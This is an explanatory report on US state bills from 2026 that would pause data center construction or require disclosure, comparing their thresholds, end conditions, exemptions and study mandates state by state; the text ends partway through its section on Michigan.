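# State data center pauses and disclosure laws in the United States, 2026

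## Why states began to consider data center pauses

A data center pause, or moratorium, is a temporary legal stop on approving or building new data centers. In 2025 many state legislatures were still competing to attract the industry. In early 2026 lawmakers in at least eleven states introduced bills to impose a statewide pause so that officials could study the facilities' effects and write rules for them. Legislators also proposed disclosure laws, which require developers, utilities or officials to report or publish facts about a data center, such as the water it uses or the terms of its deal with a county. The governors of Maine and Vermont vetoed pause bills that their legislatures had passed. New York became the first state with a statewide pause when Governor Kathy Hochul imposed one by executive order.

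### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building or campus of networked computers with its own power and cooling equipment. The computers, or servers, store files, process payments, stream video and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must remove. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a guide for members of Congress, attributes roughly half of a data center's electricity demand to computing equipment and typically another 40% to cooling.

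Companies have run small data centers for decades, but the 2026 bills mostly concern very large ones, which the industry calls hyperscale. The term has no agreed definition. Lawson and colleagues apply it to facilities with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York, sets the minimum at 100,000 square feet. Most bills instead set a threshold in megawatts (MW).

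A megawatt (MW) is one million watts. It measures how fast a facility draws electricity, so total use also depends on how long the facility runs. Scott calculates that a 100 MW data center running around the clock uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 81,000 average American homes. Industry experts cited by Scott put the average US data center at 40 MW in 2025 and expect 60 MW by 2028. Grid operators deal with many such projects at once, so they count in gigawatts (GW), each equal to 1,000 MW.

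### Who approves a project

A data center developer in the United States needs separate approvals from several bodies, rather than a license from a single agency. A pause stops one or more of those approvals.

The city or county controls land use. If its zoning code does not allow a data center on the chosen site, the developer must ask for a rezoning or a special permit. The Associated General Contractors' *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations* warns builders that procedures vary widely from place to place. The developer may then need state environmental permits for backup generator exhaust, wastewater, stormwater, and any water the facility takes directly from a river or well. Many states also require an environmental review of large projects.

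The developer also needs power, which most data centers buy from the local utility. The utility may have to build lines, substations or power plants before it can serve them. The state has considerable control over this step because its utility commission, which regulates electricity and gas companies and their prices, approves large connections and the upgrades they require. Officials have less control over water. Most data centers rely on public water systems, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), many states require those systems to serve customers within their area if they have the capacity and the water rights. Federal agencies are involved in particular parts of a project, such as construction on federal land or a new interstate gas connection.

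A legislature can intervene in most of this chain because local governments and state agencies act under state law. One Virginia proposal would have barred local governments from granting final approval to data center rezonings, special use permits and development plans, according to Engineering News-Record's *States Push Data Center Pauses to Buy Time to Gauge Impacts*. A state can also use this authority to help developers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a recent West Virginia law that bars counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way."

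### From tax breaks to restraint

West Virginia's law follows an older and still common policy of attracting the industry. Miller (2026) counted 37 states with tax incentives specifically for data centers in *State Responses to Data Center Growth*, a February briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures. All 37 offered at least an exemption from sales and use tax, which is worth a great deal to a business that buys expensive servers and replaces them every few years. Thirty-two of the states required developers to invest a minimum amount, which ranged from $5 million to $500 million. Only 17 required them to create jobs, with minimums ranging from 5 to 50.

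Those low job requirements are consistent with how few permanent workers a data center needs, which Miller put at about 10 to 20, compared with up to 1,500 during construction. The stronger fiscal argument for data centers is local property tax. Scott, citing then-Governor Glenn Youngkin, reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the densest clusters of data centers anywhere, took in $733 million in tax revenue from them in fiscal year 2023. But the county collects that money, while the state gives up the sales tax. In some states, the cost of the incentives had approached $1 billion a year.

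In 2025 legislators were still trying to attract data centers while limiting their side effects. Bernard (2025), in *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities*, reviewed state and federal bills for Tech Policy Press and found 131 that increased incentives and 160 that reduced them or sought to address the facilities' side effects. Some did both, such as an Arkansas law that extended a tax break to smaller data centers, raised the investment required of larger ones, and excluded cryptocurrency mining. Members of both parties sponsored both kinds of bill. More than 60% of the bills that increased incentives had a Democratic sponsor, and just over half of those that reduced incentives or targeted side effects had a Republican one.

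State legislators introduced data center bills faster in early 2026 than in 2025. By 20 February, MultiState (2026), a government relations firm, had counted more than 300 bills in over 30 states, compared with a little over 200 in more than 40 states in all of 2025. Totals depend on which bills are included. LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States*, which covers only bills with "data center" in the title or summary, reports 170 in early February and nearly 300 by mid-May.

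The content of the bills had changed too. Legislators in Maryland, Georgia, Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania proposed to repeal their states' sales tax exemptions for data centers, though Colorado, Rhode Island and New Hampshire were considering new incentives. The motive for repeal was not always hostility to data centers, since one Georgia senator wanted to end all tax credits, including the one for data centers, to pay for an income tax cut.

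*Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that the share of bills introducing or increasing incentives fell from 32% (about 98 of 308) in the earlier set to 11% (about 54 of 473) in the set for the 2026 legislatures. Many of those 54 rewarded developers for reducing harm, for example by bringing new nuclear power with them. The comparison is rough because some of the 2026 legislatures began work at the start of 2025, so the two sets may overlap, and because the 98 does not match the 131 that Bernard had reported a year before. Using the higher number would make the fall steeper. Bernard also tracks these bills for the Halt the Harm Network, an environmental justice group, but sponsors' support for incentives is fairly easy to count, and MultiState, which has no such affiliation, described the same shift.

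### Prices, the grid, water and secrecy

Electricity bills were the main political reason states began to consider pauses. A utility recovers the cost of new plants and power lines from its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated prices. Unless the utility commission assigns that cost to the data center, other ratepayers may pay part of it. But a large new customer also helps pay for the existing grid, which can lower other customers' prices. Economists disagree about which effect has been larger. Using utility data from 2010 to 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the arrival of data centers raised household electricity prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). The increase reached 5.6% at investor-owned utilities, but they found no effect at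 cooperatives. By comparison, the average household electricity price rose 4.9% in the year to July 2026.

EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, reaches the opposite conclusion. Because developers may choose places where power is already cheap, its analysts used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways to isolate the effect of data centers. The plan helps predict where data centers were built but, after controlling for population and the economy, probably has little other influence on today's electricity prices. By this method, doubling data center capacity lowered household prices by 3.5% for a fixed level of demand. Both studies cover years when data centers were smaller and fewer, so they are a weak guide to the effects of projects now waiting for a connection. Many voters blamed data centers regardless of the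 research. The share of people who held them responsible for higher prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later, according to Heatmap Pro polls cited in *Rising Electricity Rates*, which argues that data centers are not to blame.

Grid capacity is a separate concern, and the evidence for it is firmer. Data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) project that this share will reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3% depending on how many chips companies install and how hard they run them. The problem is partly timing, because grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center, as Lawson and colleagues note. They also cite work done for an environmental advocacy group suggesting that demand forecasts are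 too high. If they are, ratepayers could end up paying for power plants that utilities built for data centers that never opened.

Water is mainly a local problem. Data centers use a small share of the national total, but one facility can matter a great deal to the town that supplies it. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, collected figures for 65 facilities around the world, most likely large ones. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day and the highest 3.9 million. These yearly averages understate the strain, because cooling systems need most of their water on the hottest days, when other customers also use more. A water system has to size its pipes and treatment plants for the summer peak. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that a large modern data center with evaporative cooling often uses more than 1 million gallons a day at that peak,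 and that some planned sites could use up to 8 million.

Legislators often could not check any of this for a particular project. Scott cites a late 2025 report by Good Jobs First, which campaigns for openness about business subsidies. The report found that 36 states subsidized data centers and only 11 of them named the recipients. Water service agreements may limit disclosure of the price and volume, and some local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, promising developers to keep project details secret. Even the number of data centers is uncertain. Cooley and Shimabuku report counts ranging from 1,479, by the Department of Energy, to 4,982, by an industry directory, and attribute the gap to differing definitions and the lack of standard reporting.

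### Pauses as a way to buy time

For a legislator with doubts about the industry and little data, a pause had an obvious appeal. The construction magazine Engineering News-Record set out the reasoning in its article of 1 March 2026, which it later updated. The proposals differed widely in their exceptions, the magazine reported, but all of them would buy time for discussion of water, power and local electricity costs. Anna Kelles, the New York Assembly member behind that state's bill, wanted the interval for writing regulations. Christopher Jordan of the National League of Cities said that a pause lets municipalities work out "what questions to ask." (The article gives the threshold in the New York bill as 20 GW. The bill says 20 MW, a thousand times less. At 20 GW it would have caught nothing, since all the data center projects then waiting to join New York's grid came to 9.5 GW.)

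The 1 March version of the Engineering News-Record article also argued that moratoriums give governments a chance to pass disclosure laws, which could produce information for other municipalities to use when they evaluate a proposal. It cited Simon Wang, an economic mobility specialist at the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a network of about 600 community organizations concerned with fairness in banking, housing and business. Wang made the narrower point that a better understanding of what data centers can offer depends on more transparent agreements. The coalition's website carries an excerpt from the same article, so it is not a separate source.

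The argument has some force because developers are moving into rural areas. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a Pew Research Center analysis in which 87% of existing data centers were in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones were in rural areas. A rural county board facing its first proposal has only the developer's own figures for jobs, water and power. Published records from facilities elsewhere would give it something to compare them with. A county has little reason to risk losing a project by demanding disclosures that will mostly help its neighbors, so a disclosure requirement makes more sense as state law.

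A state may not need a pause to get this information. The data has to come from data centers already in operation, and a legislature can order those to report at any time. Utah's lawmakers were considering several disclosure bills in the same session. A pause can, however, hold back the next round of approvals until the reports arrive and officials have had time to read them. The delay can directly hurt some workers. A labor-management group for operating engineers in New York and New Jersey, whose members run heavy machinery on building sites, opposed New York's three-year pause bill because of the work they would lose.

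## What the pause bills of early 2026 would have done

Between January and March 2026, lawmakers in twelve states introduced bills to pause data center construction statewide. The bills differed in which data centers they covered, whose decisions they would stop, how the pause would end and what officials would have to study during it. By July none had become law in its original form.

The entries below for Georgia, Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, South Carolina and Wisconsin follow the official texts. Most thresholds and end dates for the other states come from a June comparison by the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a follow-up to Scott's brief.

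| State | Bill | Sponsor's party | Size threshold | End of pause | What it stops | Study required | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HB 1012 | Democratic, with one Republican | None | 1 March 2027 | Local permits | None | No action after January |
| Georgia | HB 1059 | Democratic | None | 31 December 2028 | Local permits | 14-member commission | Died 2 April |
| Maryland | HB 120 | Republican | None | When a law on power supply passes | Construction; state and local approvals | None | Failed after a hearing |
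| Michigan | HB 5594, HB 5595 | Both | None | 1 April 2027 | Approvals by local governments and the utility commission | None reported | Pending in June |
| Minnesota | SF 4298 | Democratic | Set by existing law (reported as 100 MW) | One year after a state report | State and local permits | Utility commission | Failed; session ended in May |
| New Hampshire | HB 1265 | Democratic | None | One year after taking effect | Start of construction | Four legislators | House rejected it 11 March |
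| New York | S 9144, A 10141 | Democratic | 20 MW | Up to three years | Permits | State agencies | Legislature passed a one-year version in June |
| Oklahoma | SB 1488 | Republican | 100 MW | 1 November 2029 | Construction | Utility commission | Died 14 May |
| South Carolina | H 5286 | Republican | About 1 MW | 1 January 2028 | Final state and local approvals; incentives | None | No vote after referral to committee |
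| South Dakota | SB 232, HB 1301 | Democratic (HB 1301) | 50 MW | 30 June 2027 | Construction and expansion | None reported | Failed |
| Vermont | S 205 | — | 100 MW for AI | 1 July 2030 | Site work, construction and operation | Utility commission | Not enacted; governor vetoed a pause |
| Virginia | HB 1515 | Democratic | 1 MW | July 2028, or when grid connection requests are met | Final local approvals | None reported | Failed |
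| Wisconsin | SB 1061, AB 1099 | Democratic | 100 MW, 5,000 servers or 10,000 square feet | When 14 conditions are in law | Operation | None | Failed 23 March |

The pause bills had sponsors from both parties. All four delegates who sponsored the Maryland bill were Republicans, according to The BayNet's *Temporary Pause on Maryland Data Centers*. In Michigan, a Republican led a package with co-sponsors from both parties, the trade site webhosting.today (2026) reported. Georgia's HB 1012 had four Democratic sponsors and one Republican, according to *Local government; construction or development of new data centers* (2026) from the bill tracker PRIA.

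### Why the counts differ

Published counts range from 11 states to 15, because legislators kept filing bills and the counts used different definitions of a pause. On 6 March, States Newsroom's *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) gave a list of 11 states compiled by Good Jobs First. That list matches the table except for Minnesota, where lawmakers had announced a bill but not yet introduced it. In mid-March, MultiState (2026) also counted 11 states, with 14 bills, but its list includes Illinois, which is not on Good Jobs First's list.

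MultiState describes the Illinois bill, HB 4172, as a three-month pause. But the bill dates from October 2025, and its title concerns how utilities recover project costs, so a search of bill titles for "moratorium" or "data center" would miss it. The summary in BillTrack50's *Utility-Project Cost Recovery* (2025) begins with a ban on requiring deposits from certain large customers that have already applied for service, which would help developers.

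Illinois lawmakers also considered a permanent restriction that resembles a pause. The *Data Center Water Transparency and Aquifer Protection Act* (2026), SB 4004, would have barred data centers from using water from the Mahomet Aquifer starting in January 2027, though existing facilities would have had until January 2028 to stop. The aquifer supplies nearly a million people in central Illinois. Developers with another source of water could still have built. The bill's sponsor, Republican Senator Chapin Rose, argued in IPM Newsroom's *Illinois lawmakers debate data center regulations* that a one-year pause would be too short to study the long-term effects on groundwater and the power system.

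Other lists include measures that would not have stopped construction statewide. For Michigan, a Reuters list that Carrier Management published on 17 April includes a House resolution calling for a pause in state incentives, rather than the bills to stop approvals. Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026) counts 14 states, and one of its examples is a Kansas bill that applies only to counties short of water.

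The Rockefeller Institute also counted 14 states in June, adding Maine and Pennsylvania to the twelve in the table. The count of 15 comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures and covers the 2025–26 session. *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a July memo from the North Dakota Legislative Council, reports this count but names only 14 of the states. It includes Delaware and omits Michigan. Adding Delaware to the Rockefeller Institute's list gives 15, so Michigan is probably the missing state.

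Georgia had two separate pause bills, so counting states also understates the number of bills. Reuters cites HB 1012, while the Rockefeller Institute and Stateside cite HB 1059. The bills have different sponsors, but they define a data center in the same words and both would have stopped local permits. The pause would have ended in March 2027 under HB 1012 and in December 2028 under HB 1059, and only HB 1059 would have required a study. On 8 June, the Rockefeller Institute still listed HB 1059 as introduced, although BillTrack50's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026) records that it died on 2 April.

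### Whose decisions the bills would have stopped

The Georgia General Assembly's *House Bill 1012* (2026) would have temporarily barred counties, cities and other local bodies from issuing permits, licenses or certificates for new data centers. State agencies could still have processed their own permits, and utilities could still have planned connections. A developer could therefore have done much of the preparatory work during the pause and been ready to build soon after it ended.

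The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5286* (2026) would have barred state and local bodies from giving final approval to any new data center before 2028. The ban would have covered rezonings, special use permits, building permits, site plans and economic incentives, including agreements that let a company pay a negotiated fee instead of property tax. Officials could still have accepted applications, held hearings and negotiated terms, so a backlog of nearly finished applications might have been waiting on 1 January 2028.

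A later South Carolina bill, *H. 5526* (2026), introduced on 14 April, would have prevented that by barring officials from even accepting an application. It would also have stopped work on any application that had not received final approval.

New Hampshire's bill instead bars any "person, business, or entity" from beginning construction, according to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1265 (2026) Detail* (2026). Such a ban can stop a developer who already has every permit, which a freeze on approvals cannot do. Maryland's HB 120 does both, barring anyone from building a data center and any state or local body from approving one. Neither bill sets a penalty or names an agency to enforce the construction ban. Enforcement might have depended on permit officials or on someone going to court.

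### When the pause would have ended

Most of the bills set an end date, after which approvals or construction could resume without further action by the legislature. The Maryland General Assembly's *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026), HB 120, would instead have continued the pause until lawmakers passed a law requiring every new data center to stand beside a natural gas plant, a nuclear plant or a small modular reactor, and to have enough new generating capacity at the site to meet its full needs.

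Maryland's sponsors were therefore using the pause to get a particular energy policy. Solar and wind power with batteries would not have met the condition. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, opposed the bill on those grounds. Its *MD House Considering Bill Encouraging Gas & Nuclear to Power Data Centers* (2026) warned that the bill would lead to more polluting power plants and more health problems.

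The Maryland Department of Legislative Services concluded in *Moratorium on Construction of New Data Centers* (2026) that the bill might lower electricity rates if it reduced the demand that drives the cost of power plants and transmission lines, but it could not reliably estimate the size of the effect. The state's Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential utility customers, pointed out that developers might build elsewhere in the area served by PJM, which operates Maryland's regional grid. Maryland customers would still pay part of the resulting costs, so the pause would protect them less if neighboring states kept building.

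Wisconsin Democrats also made the end of their pause depend on new laws, but they wanted a very different energy policy. Their draft bill, the Wisconsin Legislature's *LRB-6377/1* (2026), lists 14 conditions. One would require data centers to get all their energy from newly built renewable sources. Others would end state and local subsidies, require approval in a local referendum and protect residential customers from data centers' energy and water costs. The list also includes two disclosure measures, which would require public reporting of water and electricity use and ban nondisclosure agreements between the industry and local officials. The state's secretary of agriculture, trade and consumer protection would have decided whether state law met all 14 conditions.

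The pause in South Carolina's H 5526 would have lasted until the legislature created a "comprehensive oversight and approval process" for new data centers. This condition is harder to apply because the bill does not define "comprehensive" or name anyone to decide whether a new law qualifies. Developers and opponents could have disagreed about whether the pause was over.

Minnesota's *SF 4298* (2026) would have barred state and local permits until one year after the utility commission submitted a study of data center development. The study was due by 1 July 2027, but the commission could have extended the deadline to 1 January 2028. A study submitted on the first deadline would have kept the pause in place until July 2028, and one submitted on the second until January 2029. The Rockefeller Institute's summary describes a pause until at least July 2027, which leaves out the additional year.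 Senator Jen McEwen, the bill's sponsor, called it a two-year pause at a February rally, according to MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026).

### Projects already approved or running

A pause can halt a project after the developer has spent money on the site, so most of the bills for which official texts are available protect some existing projects. Both Georgia bills exempt permits issued before 1 July 2026. This exemption matters most for HB 1012, which would have taken effect as soon as the governor signed it, because any permit a county issued between the signing and the end of June would still have been exempt. The effective pause would have lasted eight months, from July 2026 to March 2027, and developers would have had a strong reason to rush applications through before it began.

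Maryland's narrower exemption would have covered only data centers that had received every required federal, state and local permit before the law took effect. A developer with local zoning approval but no state air permit for the backup generators would have had to stop. New Hampshire's bill would have exempted only projects already under construction, so a fully permitted project that had not begun construction could not have started.

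The Wisconsin text has no exemption. No one may "operate" a data center until the 14 conditions are in law, and the text does not distinguish between new and existing facilities. On a plain reading, which the Rockefeller Institute shares, data centers already serving customers would have had to shut down. That goes much further than the limit on new building that the sponsors described. In WisPolitics' *The Data Center Pause to Protect Act truly meets our moment* (2026), Representative Supreme Moore Omokunde called the measure "a temporary pause on the development of large-scale data centers."

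The sponsors introduced the draft as SB 1061 without correcting the wording or changing its terms, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The bill failed on 23 March, less than four weeks later.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to a temporary moratorium on AI data centers* (2026) would have barred both the construction and the operation of AI data centers, which BillTrack50 (2026) summarizes as facilities that need more than 100 MW of new electricity for AI. It would have shut down an existing facility only if Vermont already had one of that size.

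### What officials had to study

Sponsors usually defended a pause as time to gather evidence, but several bills did not assign anyone to gather it. The stated purpose of Georgia's HB 1012 is to give officials time to fully understand the effects of data centers, but the bill does not require a study. Its lead sponsor, Representative Ruwa Romman, gave The Atlanta Voice a somewhat different reason, that officials at every level needed time to put regulations in place. South Carolina's H 5286 does not require a study either. Maryland lawmakers had less need to require one in HB 120 because in 2025 they had already ordered a state study of environmental, energy and economic effects, without stopping construction. The final report was due by 1 September 2026.

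Oklahoma's SB 1488 would have imposed a pause of more than three years and required the Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, to study data centers. The commission would have examined their effects on utility rates, property values and water, including aquifers, streams, lakes and wastewater treatment plants, and identified the best locations for them. Cooper's *Senate Fiscal Summary* estimated the cost to the state at $300,000 to $400,000. In the Oklahoma Senate's *Senator Sacchieri Files Legislation to Address Unknown Impacts of Data Centers*, Senator Kendal Sacchieri, the Republican sponsor, presented the bill as a way to examine long-term effects on the state's infrastructure and resources. The bill died on 14 May.

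New Hampshire's HB 1265 assigns the study to a committee of three House members and one senator, and limits it to the "environmental impact" of data centers. At the hearing, the sponsor, Democratic Representative Peter Schmidt, described a wider inquiry that would also cover electric rates and noise (Rayno, 2026, *Lawmakers Want to Ban Data Center Construction for a Year*). The committee's first report is due on 1 November 2025, an obvious drafting error because the House took up the bill two months after that date.

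The final report was due on 1 November 2026. If the legislature had passed the bill in June 2026, the pause would have lasted until about August 2027, leaving roughly nine months to act on the findings. All but one piece of the remote testimony listed in FastDemocracy's *prohibiting the construction of data centers in the state* (2025) supported the bill, but the committee voted 15–0 against it and the full House rejected it by voice vote.

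The timing is worse in Georgia's HB 1059, which would have ended its pause on 31 December 2028, nine months before its study was due. The Georgia General Assembly's *Data Center Impact Assessment and Development Moratorium Act of 2026* (2026) would have created a 14-member commission to carry out a three-year study and report by 1 October 2029. Local governments could have started approving data centers again before they saw the findings or the recommended zoning rules. The commission's membership might also have caused disputes, because the governor's three appointees all had to come from electricity providers and the bill reserved no seat for a local government, an environmental group or residents living near data centers.

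McEwen's Minnesota bill has the most detailed instructions for the required report. Besides energy and water, the utility commission must examine metal use, threatened species, jobs, tax revenue, tax breaks, and the treaty rights and cultural practices of Tribal Nations. It must consult Tribal governments and hold at least two public comment periods. Any contractor hired to write the report must show that it does not work for a data center developer or receive money from one. The bill failed when the legislature adjourned in May without passing new restrictions.

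The Minnesota commission would also have had to analyze "how and for what purpose" companies use the state's data centers. This is unusual because state bills rarely address artificial intelligence itself. Bernard found that opposition to AI commonly motivates activists who fight local projects but almost never appears in state legislation. The problems listed in Georgia's HB 1059 are typical: strain on the grid and water supply, noise, generator exhaust, higher utility bills and the loss of land for housing. None of these depends on what the servers compute. Even Vermont's bill, which singles out AI data centers, has the stated purpose of protecting ratepayers and public safety, and it assigns the study to the utility commission.

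The federal pause bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March would halt data center construction until Congress passed AI legislation, including government review of AI products before their release, according to S&P Global (2026). The bill also calls for policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share the wealth it creates.

### How the bills would have treated a 60 MW data center

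A hypothetical 60 MW project, proposed in early 2026 and still without permits, shows how much the thresholds matter. That is about the average size expected by 2028.

Bills in eight of the twelve states would have stopped the project, based on the thresholds that the Rockefeller Institute reports. The bills in Virginia (1 MW), South Carolina (5 MW), New York (20 MW) and South Dakota (50 MW) have thresholds low enough to cover it, and those in Georgia, Maryland, Michigan and New Hampshire have no size threshold. The bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota, Vermont and Wisconsin, all listed at 100 MW, would have let it proceed.

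Wisconsin would have been the ninth state to stop a 60 MW data center. Its bill covers any facility that meets one of three thresholds: 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet or 100 MW. The Rockefeller Institute describes two proposed data centers in New York, one with 200 MW in 250,000 square feet and the other with 300 MW in 500,000. At those densities, a 60 MW data center would occupy 75,000 to 100,000 square feet, far above the 10,000 square foot threshold.

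In South Carolina, the 5 MW threshold belongs to H 5526, the April bill. The earlier H 5286 has no separate size limit, but its definition of a data center includes equipment that handles at least one megawatt of power and cooling. A 60 MW project would fall under both bills. Minnesota's bill gives no number and relies on definitions in existing state law. Vermont's threshold counts only new electricity for AI, so even a 150 MW facility built for ordinary data storage might have been able to proceed.

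The result also depends on how far the project has progressed. Suppose the same project has all its local permits by May 2026 but is still waiting for a state air permit and has not begun construction. Georgia's exemption would have protected it, and the state could have issued the remaining permit. Maryland's exemption would not have applied, because the project lacked one permit. South Carolina's H 5286 would have prevented the state from approving the air permit before 2028. In New Hampshire, the developer could have obtained the permit but would have had to wait a year to start building.

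A 100 MW threshold might also have encouraged developers to propose projects just below it, or to split a 120 MW project into two of 60 MW. Georgia's bills and South Carolina's H 5526 make splitting a project harder by defining a data center to include a campus or a group of interconnected facilities. Wisconsin's definition refers only to "a facility," but its low floor-area threshold would probably have covered each half anyway.

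## Why most pause bills stalled

On 13 March 2026, none of the 14 statewide pause bills that MultiState was tracking had passed its first chamber. This was partly because some bills were new. Michigan's package, for example, was only two weeks old. But committees in South Dakota and Virginia had already declined to advance pause bills, and one of the Michigan package's lead sponsors doubted it would pass. Several lawmakers in these states who declined to back a pause supported other limits on data centers.

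### South Dakota

Two South Dakota bills would have stopped data center construction until 30 June 2027. *House Bill 1301* (2026), from Representative Erin Healy, a Democrat, would have covered data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The Rockefeller Institute lists its threshold as 50 MW, but that figure comes from *Senate Bill 232* (2026), sponsored by Senator Taffy Howard, a Republican. The state's biggest data center uses at most 30 MW (Haiar, 2026, *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*), so both bills mainly concerned facilities that South Dakota did not yet have.

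Besides imposing a pause, Healy's bill would have made data centers pay the full cost of their electric service, post a bond for their dismantling and file annual reports for publication. The House State Affairs Committee killed it 10 to 2 on 18 February. According to the South Dakota Legislature's *Minutes* (2026), the five people who testified for it represented only themselves. The six opponents represented the governor's economic development office, two power suppliers, the developer Applied Digital, the technology trade group NetChoice and Clean Grid Alliance. The minutes do not record their arguments, and some may have objected to the cost rules as much as to the pause.

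A Senate committee considered Howard's bill the same day and narrowed it first. The South Dakota Legislature's *Amendment 232A* (2026) exempted projects that had every approval, permit and grid connection agreement before July 2026. It also replaced the 50 MW threshold with four tests, and the pause would have applied to a data center that met any two of them:

- more than 250,000 square feet of space
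- a peak demand of at least 50 MW
- use for training AI models or other large-scale machine learning
- shared space with undisclosed end users

The pause would not have applied to a 60 MW, 100,000-square-foot data center that stored files for named customers, because it would have met only one test. A much smaller AI training site with undisclosed users would have met two.

A motion to approve the amended bill failed 3–5, as FastDemocracy's *SB 232* (2026) records. A motion to kill the bill then tied 4–4. Senators argued over whether they could vote again, then tabled the bill 5–3. Howard told reporters that the committee had sided with industry lobbyists over residents, according to KOTA Radio.

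That committee also approved SB 135, the "Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens," by 5 votes to 4. It was written by Senator Chris Karr and House Speaker Jon Hansen, who voted against Healy's pause that afternoon. For data centers with a peak demand of 10 MW or more, the enrolled text of the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 135* (2026) protects local authority and shields residents from costs.

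Electricity providers must write separate terms for these data centers and recover all costs "fairly attributed" to them, including costs left behind if a data center closes or cuts its demand. Before a data center opens, its operator must tell each local water provider how much water it expects to use, and the provider must decide in writing whether the local supply can support it. The state's Board of Water Management can limit the data center's water use, and it must publish the average water use that operators report twice a year.

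The local authority clause bars the state from limiting the power of counties and cities to restrict or prohibit data centers. West Virginia's law does the opposite and bars local limits. The clause does not guarantee counties the power to allow data centers, so a later statewide pause would probably be compatible with its wording.

SB 135 originally also banned tax exemptions for data centers, but senators removed that section on the floor, according to SDPB's *Legislating Data Centers* (2026). Governor Larry Rhoden signed the bill on 24 March. Senator Red Dawn Foster said she would have preferred a full moratorium but was grateful for the progress, according to Thompson's *South Dakota passes ‘Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens’* (2026). An organizer for Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led group, objected that the state had not consulted tribal governments.

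The law sets no penalties and does not specify what happens if a water provider decides that the supply is too small. Frank Kloucek, a Democratic candidate for South Dakota's utility commission, said the new laws "lack any teeth" and called for a one-year pause (Haiar, 2026, *South Dakota utility regulator candidates clash over AI data center pause*). His Republican opponent, Don Haggar, called the proposal "reckless and pandering" and favored judging each project on its merits.

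### Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest data center market, with more than 500 operating data centers, according to Virginia Business. The text of the state's pause bill, HB 1515, contains no one-year limit, and Cardinal News (2026) reports that its sponsor, Delegate Irene Shin, is from Fairfax County. MultiState instead describes the bill as a one-year measure from a Loudoun County Democrat.

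The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1515* (2026) would have barred local governments from giving final approval to a new data center until utilities had fulfilled "all pending requests" from data centers for grid connections or until 1 July 2028, whichever came first. The date would almost certainly have come first. Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026) put the contracts between Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, and data center customers at 47 GW, about five times the total for all data center projects then waiting to connect to New York's grid.

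The network, which supported the bill, used that backlog to argue that a pause would do the industry little harm. Most of the projects closest to a final power agreement, about 10 GW, probably had local approval already and could have gone ahead. The pause would have kept newer projects out of the queue behind them and discouraged speculators from buying land near power lines in the hope of a faster connection. On this reasoning, developers with approved sites stood to gain from HB 1515.

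The House Rules Committee did not take up the offer. On 2 February, a subcommittee recommended postponing the bill, and four days later the full committee continued it to 2027 by voice vote, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026). The full committee acted two weeks after Shin introduced the bill, and the voice vote meant that no delegate had to take a recorded position. Some lists count the bill as failed, which is correct for 2026, but the House can still return to it.

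Virginia's Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so they had options other than a pause. Legislators filed at least 28 data center bills, and the House voted 90–7 for one that would require developers to study noise near homes and schools. A spokesperson for Governor Abigail Spanberger said local leaders know their communities best and the state could help them decide whether to accept data centers. John McAuliff, a Loudoun County Democrat who sponsored bills on power costs and generators, told Virginia Business that the General Assembly's job was to get Virginians "a better deal" from the companies, not "to try to shut them all down."

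Legislators also had a budget reason to let data center construction continue. Senator Danica Roem estimated that ending the sales tax exemption for data centers would raise $1 billion in the first year of the budget and $1.1 billion in the second, but the state can collect that money only if companies keep buying equipment.

### Michigan

Michigan's three-bill package had more Republican than Democratic sponsors. Representative Jennifer Wortz, a Republican, led it, and Dylan Wegela, a Democrat, introduced one of the bills. HB 5594 would have barred local governments and the state environment department from issuing permits before 1 April 2027. It would also have barred anyone from starting to operate a data center, with a fine of up to $1,000 a day, according to BillTrack50. The fines would have totaled at most $365,000 a year, which is small compared with the cost of the $7 billion data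 center that Oracle and OpenAI were planning in Saline Township.

HB 5595 would have had more effect on a project of that size. According to *2026 House Bill 5595* (2026), it would have banned the utility commission from approving any contract, tariff, discount or rate for a data center. The commission had fast-tracked the Saline Township contracts in December, and Attorney General Dana Nessel had asked it to reopen the case so ratepayer groups could submit testimony.

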